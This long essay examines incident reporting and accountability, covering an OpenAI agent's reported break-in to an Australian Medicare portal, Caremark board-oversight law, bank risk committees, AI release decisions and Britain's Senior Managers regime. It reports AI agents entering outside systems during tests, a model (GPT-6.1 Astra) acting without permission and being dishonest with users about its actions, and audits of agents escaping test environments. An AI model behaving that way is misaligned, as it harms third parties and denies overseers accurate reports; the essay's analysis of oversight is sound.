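There is a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI's search covered billions of test and training runs, and a search that large will turn up many suspicious events that prove harmless. If the company reported each one, agencies would spend their time on false alarms, and their staff might start to skim the reports.

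A false alarm usually costs much less than a flaw that nobody fixes. Suppose checking a mistaken notice takes an agency 10 hours and costs $1,000, while a real flaw left open for another month has a 2% chance of letting in an attacker who does $5 million of damage. Hearing about a real flaw a month earlier is then worth $100,000 on average, so early notice is worthwhile if more than about one in 100 notices is correct. These figures are invented, and the break-even point rises if false alarms make staff careless, but a company would still have to be wrong very often before silence became the better policy.

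There was less doubt in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, so presumably only its extent remained uncertain. Meanwhile, the flaw in the portal remained. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that exploiting a security flaw used to take roughly two and a half years, but that AI had cut this to about 10 hours, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. Even if that figure is far too low, 29 days gave another intruder plenty of time to exploit the flaw.

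A public announcement deserves more caution than a private warning. If a company announces a flaw before anyone has fixed it, attackers learn about it too. Criminals can also use a disclosure rule against their victim. In November 2023 a gang complained to the SEC that a software company it had attacked had not disclosed the attack, although the new disclosure rule, Item 1.05, wasn't yet in force. American banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the rule, partly because early disclosure can interfere with an investigation.

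Companies can also confuse investors by disclosing too much. After the SEC's rule took effect, several used Item 1.05 for incidents that they hadn't found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official, Erik Gerding, encouraged companies to report such incidents under a different item, so that investors could tell which ones were material.

NIS2's staged reports are a good model for the private warning. The first message has to go out within 24 hours and can be very short. In the Medicare incident, it needed to include the name of the portal, the date of the break-in, a warning that the flaw might still be open, and the phone number of someone who could answer questions. OpenAI could have sent that in August and spent the next month finding out whether the agent had seen patient records.

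### Services Australia's own record

Australian politicians were right to criticise the delay, but Services Australia has often been late itself. Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal data. If the breach is serious enough, the organisation must then notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. OpenAI took 29 days from record to email, which would have been within the assessment period if the rule had applied.

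The Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia missed the 30-day requirement in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. From July 2019 to June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Performance had improved by the first quarter of 2025–26. The agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents were rated "partly effective" in an earlier audit (GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024)).

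Part of the difficulty is the number of incidents. The agency recorded 11,413 privacy incidents in 2024–25, about 31 a day, and only 89 notifiable data breaches, or about one for every 128 incidents. Staff who have to find the notifiable breaches among so many reports will sometimes be slow, and a law that brings in many more reports from AI companies would add to their queue unless the government also pays for people to read them.

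The audit figures suggest that a statutory deadline doesn't by itself make an organisation act quickly, since Services Australia had one for years and usually missed it. The figures concern personal data, so they don't measure how quickly the agency handles a tip about a faulty website.

### What has changed since

OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately and then send regular updates. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day on this kind of review and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would report any such access "within a matter of days or sooner".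 Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

On 12 October, the parliamentary committee that held the hearing advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert could then report a breach without waiting for the company to decide that it was serious. This would work only if the expert could see the security team's records as they were written, because an expert who relied on briefings from managers would still have to wait for staff to escalate the incident.

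The government also ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. When the breach was announced, Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems hadn't detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but kept the findings secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The public therefore can't learn from the review why the warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, although the tabled emails explain part of the delay.

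Three recommendations bear on reporting, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes them. The government should:

- consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents
- explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them
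- consider new criminal penalties, possibly including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government plans to announce national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027. It also plans a new regulator that can impose large fines. OpenAI seems unlikely to face charges over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation.

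The second and third recommendations could work against each other. A company that risks prosecution for what its model did has a reason not to search old test records carefully, and OpenAI found this breach by searching. Legal protection can reduce that risk. Australia already limits how the government may use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents, and the review suggests something similar for AI. The protection should cover what the company reports but leave the authorities free to prosecute with evidence they obtain elsewhere. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

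Near misses are worth reporting because a failed attempt may reveal a problem before it causes harm. The agent's failed attempt to get data from the health institute was a near miss, though the break-in probably followed too soon for a report to have prevented it. Since agents may fail in this way very often, companies could report near misses in monthly batches and keep urgent notices for cases where an agent entered a system.

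According to HeadTopics, Albanese has said that the standards will require a proper way of notifying the government, but he has not said how long companies will have to do it. The start of that period matters as much as its length. If it began only when a company had confirmed all the facts, OpenAI could have taken the same 29 days and still reported on time. The law could instead start the period when any employee first records a reasonable suspicion that an agent entered an outside system, because investigators can check the date of that record. Companies would also need a single address for reports, monitored day and night by someone with the authority to wake the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

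## What should reach the board, and does board oversight work?

The board of directors is the highest level a matter can reach inside an organisation. Most directors have other jobs and know far less about an AI system than the managers who run it. But directors set limits on how much risk the managers may take, and they can remove the chief executive. They can also hire outside investigators who report to the board, which helps when the people who would normally investigate may have caused the problem. At TD Bank, the board could have overruled the executives who kept the compliance budget flat.

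Directors have very little time to consider AI matters. Suppose a bank's board meets eight times a year for five hours each time and spends a tenth of that time on AI. The board would have four hours a year for the subject, so if managers brought it 60 matters, each would get four minutes. The bank therefore has to decide in advance what the directors need to know and how soon.

| When the board hears | Examples |
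|---|---|
| At once | The bank's AI has wrongly frozen thousands of accounts. An AI agent has entered another organisation's systems. The chief executive has cancelled an order to stop a system. A lawyer believes that a system is unlawful, and managers want to keep using it. |
| At the next meeting | A model has exceeded a risk limit for longer than the board allows. Managers want AI to make a kind of decision that people make now. An executive has rejected a written safety warning from trained staff. |
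| In a regular summary | The number of escalated cases, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the time staff took to stop faulty systems. |

"At once" means someone phones a named director, such as the chair of the board's risk committee, within hours. Responders shouldn't wait for the board's permission, because no board could have met in time to stop losses like Knight Capital's. The call lets the directors judge whether the right people are leading the response.

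If only the chief executive can contact the board, the board may never hear about the chief executive's mistakes. The head of internal audit, the chief risk officer and the chief lawyer should each be able to phone a director without asking permission. They should also meet the directors regularly without the chief executive, so that a call from one of them doesn't look like a betrayal.

A regular summary should include the worst case as well as the average. If staff stopped 29 faulty systems in ten minutes each but took nine hours to stop the thirtieth, the average would be under half an hour, and directors who saw only that figure wouldn't know that anything had gone badly wrong.

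### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what their directors owe shareholders. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system that brings them information, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Both breaches require bad faith, so a board that tries to oversee the company but fails isn't liable.

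Shareholders usually bring Caremark claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A customer whose account a bank wrongly froze gets nothing from the claim, even if the directors lose.

The best-known case about a missing system is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about food safety, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for discussing the subject and no rule about which reports should reach the directors. A lower court dismissed the claim because the company had some safety controls. The Supreme Court reversed, since controls inside the factories don't inform the directors. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to accept the allegations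 as true.

The court emphasized that Blue Bell made a single product, which people would buy only if they thought it was safe. A company that sells little except access to its AI models looks similar, so its directors would be unwise to leave model safety entirely to managers. The board of a bank with hundreds of models probably doesn't need a separate process for one fraud model, but it does need some way to hear when that model goes badly wrong.

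In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* extended the duty of oversight to corporate officers, the senior executives who run the business. The defendant was the company's former head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. Officers have to watch for red flags in their own areas and either deal with them or report them upward. They also can't dismiss credible information that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department.

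This part of the law fits escalation best because it applies to the people between the directors and the staff who notice a problem. A chief information security officer who kept quiet after learning that AI agents had broken into another company could be liable, though officers are liable only if they act in bad faith. The duty generally wouldn't apply to an on-call engineer who decided that a test could continue, because she isn't an officer.

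In March 2023 the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023). The directors had responded to the warnings they received, which is usually enough for dismissal.

### Why claimants seldom win

The judge who decided Caremark called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Besides proving bad faith, shareholders normally have to show at the outset, with specific facts, that the board can't fairly decide for itself whether to sue. Those facts usually come from the company's own records. Amendments to Delaware law have narrowed shareholders' access to those records, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (2025).

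Boeing's directors have faced two of these cases. After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the court let a shareholder claim proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its type. The board also created an aerospace safety committee, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). In January 2024 a door plug came off another Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again.

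This time the court dismissed the case, on 13 August 2026. The shareholders had argued that the many reports to the board about manufacturing problems were themselves a red flag. According to Nelles, Traps and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, the judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The reports also described what managers were doing about the problems, which suggested that the system was working. Nelles and colleagues belong to the law firm that defended Boeing, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* also says the ruling takes a narrower view of liability than other recent ones.

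The ruling makes sense as law, because directors shouldn't face more liability for asking for more information. But it provides little evidence about whether the safety committee worked. The door plug came off anyway, and nobody knows how many other faults the committee helped to prevent.

The standard could also encourage vague reports. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and closely relate to the harm that follows. A report that "agent safety remains an area of focus" clearly fails that test, while "Our agents have entered another company's systems, and the team wants to restart the test on Monday" probably meets it. Directors can act only on the second report, but it also increases their legal exposure if they don't, so managers and lawyers may prefer the first. A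 board can counter this by requiring every urgent report to state the worst plausible outcome and the decision needed from the board.

Some claims survive. In 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed one against the directors of Regions, a bank that was slow to end illegal overdraft practices. In 2026 it allowed claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). Few cases get much further. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first Caremark trial to involve a director of a public company, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

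No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest comparison may be the lawsuit over the theft of data on 500 million Marriott guests. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery treated cybersecurity as a serious concern for boards but dismissed the claim against Marriott's directors, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (Troutman Pepper, 2021).

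A federal court in California may be the first to address board oversight of AI, in a case that a shareholder brought in April 2026 against Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors. The shareholder sued after several copyright lawsuits against the company. The complaint links a fall of more than 25% in Adobe's share price to the first of those lawsuits, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). These are allegations, and they concern harm to investors. A case about people whom an AI system wrongly refused or reported would be harder to bring, because shareholders would first have to show that the company had suffered a loss.

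### Do risk committees make banks safer?

Case law can show whether directors tried to oversee risk, but the best evidence on whether their oversight reduces it comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) used company filings to score risk management at 72 listed American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The score reflects how well the board oversaw risk, whether one officer was in charge of risk across the bank, and how important that officer was.

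Their main outcome was tail risk, a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on its worst days:

*tail risk = −(average daily return on the worst 5% of days in the year)*

In a year with 250 trading days, the measure covers the worst 12 or 13. If the bank's shares lost an average of 6% on those days, its tail risk was 6%.

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks.

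None of this proves that risk managers or directors made the banks safer. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also set up a strong risk committee, because its executives like both. In an invented example, 10 of 20 banks have a risk committee, and these committees achieve nothing at all:

| | Cautious banks (tail risk 4%) | Aggressive banks (tail risk 8%) | Average tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|
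| With a committee | 8 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Without a committee | 2 | 8 | 7.2% |

Banks with committees could have a third less tail risk even if the committees changed nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli examined this problem and found that banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, which suggests that some banks have a more aggressive culture. A bank might also cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time after a scare. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes in attitude couldn't explain the whole pattern, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the explanations are very difficult to separate.

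The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment by requiring listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. A bank with $10.5 billion is otherwise much like one with $9.5 billion, so if committees reduce risk, the banks just above the line should be noticeably safer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison and found no causal effect. Bank risk did fall after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the committees reduced it.

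The 2019 paper reported the same result for chief risk officers, whom the rules required at larger banks, but that finding looks weak. In notes on the journal version, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) explained that they could not estimate the officers' effect because too few banks had between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets.

The result for committees also applies only to banks near the threshold. A bank that sets up a committee because the law demands one may do it half-heartedly, and a bank with $10 billion in assets may not need one. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that many large, complex banks had set up a committee before the law required it. They too found that setting one up didn't reduce risk on average, but argued that one can still be useful. If directors trust the bank's figures, they may sensibly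 let it take more risk.

Together, these studies give little reason to think that requiring a board committee will reduce risk by itself. The evidence for risk managers with real standing is more encouraging, but it is mostly correlational. All of the studies measure what happens to the bank. A bank could wrongly freeze 10,000 accounts without any visible effect on its share price, so research on tail risk can't show whether a board protects customers from AI.

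### How many boards oversee AI?

In 2025 the accounting firm EY examined the filings of 80 of the 100 largest American companies. It found that about 40% had assigned oversight of AI to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee was the most common choice.

Companies probably changed their disclosures faster than they changed their boards' practices. They also have a new reason to disclose. State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* reports that Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, may now recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the SEC recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI.

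A sentence in a filing that assigns AI oversight to the audit committee doesn't show how often the committee discusses AI, what managers must bring to it or whether it has ever stopped anything. Many audit committees already oversee accounts, auditors and cybersecurity. Investors would learn more if companies disclosed how many AI matters managers escalated to the board in a year and how many of those the board sent back.

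### Who decides at the AI developers?

At an AI developer, the most important decision for the board may be whether to release a model. Many developers publish a safety framework that describes how they make that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%.

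Governance had the widest gap between what companies promise and what they evidently could promise. The median score was 20%, but a company that matched the best of the 12 on every governance criterion would score 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role like a chief risk officer's. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it.

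These scores measure only documents, so a company could have an excellent audit team and not mention it, or promise one and ignore it. The researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, and the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by some of them, so other people might weight the criteria differently. Some of the low scores also reflect how new the field is. But the finding about vetoes doesn't depend much on the weights, since a reader can check whether a framework names the person who decides.

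Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why. California's SB 53 could make this worse, because it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to commit to less.

OpenAI and Anthropic both revise their frameworks, so the following table describes the arrangements they published in 2025.

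| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Internal reviewers and outside experts |
| Decides | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Oversees | Board, mainly through its Safety and Security Committee | Board, together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's committee has more power over a single release than Anthropic's trust does. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if executives had approved it. The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, who can replace the chief executive. That should make the board more independent, but choosing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

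### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it did what people wanted. It sometimes acted without asking permission, and it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done.

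Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between a model that seems lazy because it stops to ask too often and one that may exceed its authority because it never gives up. Someone therefore had to judge how much overreach was too much, but neither Jain's statement nor the press accounts identify who did.

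The release could have been stopped in at least three ways. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against it, with the chief executive or his designee agreeing. The managers responsible for the model may have withdrawn it before it reached the group. Or the Safety and Security Committee may have halted it. If executives made the decision, they can presumably reverse it, and their decision isn't evidence of whether the board would have stopped them. If the committee halted the release, it used a power that executives can't override, and other companies could cite that as a precedent.

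The decision is still good evidence that safety tests can change OpenAI's plans. The company gave up a launch it wanted and announced this the day before its annual developer conference. But customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost less than a company with nothing else to sell would have. A board faces a harder test when executives want to release a model and the safety staff don't. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its oversight by publishing which body approved or refused each release and whether the advisers agreed.

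### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after that announcement, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
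2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This resembles the three lines model with a board committee above it. Having the auditor report to the committee is the most useful part, because directors who hear only from managers can't easily tell whether the controls work. It also addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in internal audit, at least for the companies that signed.

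But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump himself called it "self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, one company's auditor could spend three months trying to make agents escape from a test environment while another's spends a week reading policies, and both companies could report that they had passed an independent audit.

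The company also needs to define what makes the committee independent. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that a director who owed his whole career to the chief executive's family could judge him impartially. An AI company's directors may have invested in it, sold it computing power or known its founder for years. A committee that has to make executives fix a problem also needs the authority to delay a release until they do.

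Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If an auditor writes to the directors of a Delaware company that its agents can escape from their test environment, the directors will find it hard to claim that nobody warned them. That gives managers a reason to ask the auditor for milder wording before the letter goes out. American law deals with this problem in financial audits by making a listed company's audit committee, not its management, responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor. An AI company could do the same, and let the auditor send the first draft straight to the committee.

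## Does escalation keep the institution accountable, or spread the blame?

A decision can pass through an analyst, a lawyer, a panel and the board without anyone having to answer for it. Bovens's definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* helps to explain why. He defines it as a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum (such as a court, an auditor or a superior). The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

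The consequences can be informal, and the forum needn't impose them itself. An ombudsman who can't punish an agency can still expose it to a parliament that can. But if the actor can't face any consequences, it is only supplying information. Bovens also separates accountability from control. Stop authority, for example, is a form of control that lets someone halt a model but doesn't make anyone justify having used it.

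Referring a case to a superior only settles who will make the decision. Accountability comes afterwards, when that person has to defend it. A superior can serve as a forum for the analyst, but only if he questions her about her work and can do something about a bad answer. If he just takes over the case, he becomes the next actor and needs a forum of his own.

### Eleven days without the money

Suppose a roofing company in Leeds receives £38,000 from a council for repairing a school. The council has never paid the company before, and the company changed its director two weeks ago. On Thursday 5 March 2026, the fraud model at the company's bank gives the payment an 83% probability of fraud, and the bank's software freezes the account.

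On Friday morning the owner, who has 12 employees waiting for their wages, emails the council's purchase order to the bank. The analyst thinks the payment looks genuine, but her software doesn't show customers' emails, and she can only confirm a freeze or refer the case. She refers it to her manager, who asks a lawyer whether the bank may hold the money. The lawyer says it may, so the manager adds the case to the list for a five-person fraud panel. The panel meets on Tuesday and keeps the freeze. The following Monday somebody finally phones the council, and the bank unfreezes the account.

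When a case is escalated, everyone who handled it can point to someone else. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He argued for judging each official by what they caused and whether they could have done otherwise, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or everyone at once.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) later addressed the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If that excuses one person, it excuses all of them in turn. He recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It is hard to say who harmed the roofing company, but it was clearly the manager who left the account frozen over the weekend without phoning the council. He can't plead ignorance of the purchase order if he never asked whether the customer had sent anything. The analyst has a much better excuse, because she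 had no authority to release the money.

Still, failing to make one phone call seems a small fault compared with 12 people going without wages. Thompson accepts that individual faults often add up to less than the harm an organisation does. He proposes naming overseers in advance, with the independence and knowledge to find faults in how the organisation works, and holding them responsible if they fail to do so. At this bank, an overseer would have to explain why analysts couldn't see customers' emails. Thompson admits that this adds more people among whom responsibility is divided, and that an overseer may learn most from friends inside the organisation, which makes her less independent of it.

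### Blaming the analyst

The bank may prefer a simpler explanation, that the analyst "failed to obtain supporting documents" and needs more training. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in her position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame, which protects the reputation of a technology they had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by switching off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and the operators relied on misleading readings. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish claims that the blame the operators received was out of proportion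 to what they could see and do, not that they did nothing wrong.

The same thing happens in offices. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare or housing are often the first to take the blame when a system produces biased results.

Escalation can protect the analyst or make her position worse. If the bank keeps her note that the payment looked genuine, she can prove that she objected. But if it gives her the right to refer any case and then doubles her caseload, every wrong freeze she didn't refer will look like her fault. Before deciding how much of the blame is hers, an investigator should therefore establish what she could see, what she could change and how long she had. An analyst who had the purchase order on her screen and ignored it would deserve much more blame.

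### When a complaint can't change anything

Even if the bank records exactly who did what and treats the analyst fairly, the owner's complaint may not lead it to fix the problem. Suppose he phones on Friday and reaches someone who can't see why the bank froze the account and can't release it. Weeks later the complaints team apologises and pays him £150. The people who set the model's threshold never hear about his complaint, so the next roofing company with a new director has the same problem.

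The economist Dan Davies calls arrangements like this accountability sinks. In his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, he says a sink has to "break a link" between the person affected and the operation of the system. Adding levels of escalation can create a sink if each new level applies the policy but none can change it. A bank could test for this by counting how many complaints in a year led it to change a model, a threshold or a procedure.

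Davies wrote in a later post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, that managers create some accountability sinks on purpose to protect themselves, while others come from making decisions on an industrial scale. He also doubts that the question of who is really to blame always has an answer. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had several causes. Managers at the company that made the rocket boosters overruled engineers who had warned against launching, the company and NASA communicated poorly about the risk, NASA had relaxed its launch policy, and competition for funding pushed NASA to keep launching.

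That is a good reason to be wary of looking for one culprit after a disaster, but it is a weaker objection to naming someone responsible beforehand. The bank can make one executive answerable for its freezes without claiming that she caused every mistake.

### One name or five?

The panel's five members could notice more than a single reviewer could, but each might skip the file, assuming the other four would read it. The economics article *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* argues that declaring one person responsible can solve this free-rider problem.

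In an invented example, a named decider reads the whole file 90% of the time. If each panel member independently reads it with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of them does is

*1 − (1 − r)⁵*

At *r* = 50%, the chance that at least one panel member has read the file is about 97%, so the panel does better than the named person. At *r* = 20%, it is only about 67%. The panel matches the named person when each member reads about 37% of the files. But if only one member has read the file, that member must also persuade the four who haven't, and a panel that meets on Tuesdays can't approve a wage payment on a Friday.

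A named person on duty is therefore better for decisions about a single account. That person may consult colleagues but may not delay the decision to wait for them. A committee is still better for deciding whether the model stays in use, because that draws on law, statistics and lending. The chair should have to answer for the result, and the minutes should record who disagreed. Bovens thinks that holding every member responsible can work for small bodies of equals, such as a cabinet, but is usually too crude for a large organisation.

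Institutions often avoid naming individuals, even in hindsight. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately assigning no individual blame. A co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors would have torn the commission apart. Thompson replies that an account without individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next person in the job. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack has the same weakness because it does not name anyone who ordered containment.

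Staff may hide mistakes if every named person is punished. The bank can reduce that risk by treating honest errors differently from carelessness. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires only that the actor *may* face consequences.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Britain has required banks to assign responsibilities to named senior managers since 2016, and later extended the rules to most other financial firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business she answers for. The firm also keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together. The regulators, mainly the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), are the forum to which these managers answer.

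A regulator can act against a manager under the "duty of responsibility" if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

One wrong freeze may not break any rule, so the test might never apply to the roofing company's case. But if the model had wrongly frozen hundreds of companies and those freezes had broken a rule, the regulator could ask what the responsible manager knew and what she did about it. She could point to the figures she had asked for, the objections she had followed up and the authority she had given staff to release wages at weekends, without having to show that every freeze was right.

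Mondaq's *The King's Speech* (2026) reports that no regulator had brought a case under this duty by May 2026, and that the regime is generally seen as a good way to define senior people's responsibilities. The regime's conduct rules include a similar test, which has led to at least one relevant penalty. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them couldn't use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. The case is probably relevant to executives who rely on an AI vendor's assurances.

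The lack of cases under the duty could mean that managers behave better because they know they are responsible, or that the threat of punishment is empty. The record of penalties doesn't show which.

The government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell the FCA about changes to statements of responsibilities. The Treasury also plans to remove the statutory requirements for these statements, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). If a bank made a different executive responsible for its fraud model in January, the regulator's copy might still name the previous executive in June, so the bank should keep its own dated list of who is responsible for what.

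In October 2026 the regulators proposed larger changes. They would abolish certification, under which firms check every year that staff in potentially harmful roles are fit for them (National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026)). Firms would also no longer need approval before appointing a head of internal audit or the chair of a risk committee, and would only have to notify the regulators (National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026)). Chief executives would still need approval. The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and apply them about six months later (Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026)).

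Removing a regulator's prior check seems a modest loss for most of these roles, because the named person stays responsible. Removing it is harder to justify for the head of internal audit, who may be the only person a junior employee can turn to when her managers won't listen.

None of this creates separate rules for AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. The FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The regime doesn't yet cover regulated payments firms, so if the roofing company kept its money with one,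 that firm wouldn't need to name a senior manager under these rules.

### Does personal liability make managers pass everything up?

A manager who fears a fine may refer every doubtful case to a panel so that he can point to its decision later. The roofing company's case looks a bit like this, because the manager asked the lawyer whether the bank could legally hold the money, which protected him, and apparently nobody asked whether it should. If all managers referred cases this way, panels would spend their time on easy ones while customers waited.

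The reasonable steps test should discourage needless escalation, because it covers how a manager runs her area. If 300 customers are waiting for a panel because nobody dares to decide, she has to explain the backlog. A bank can also require whoever refers a case to recommend a decision and state why they can't make it themselves, then send back cases they had the authority to decide. Managers may also fear the duty more than they need to, since there has been no case under it in ten years.

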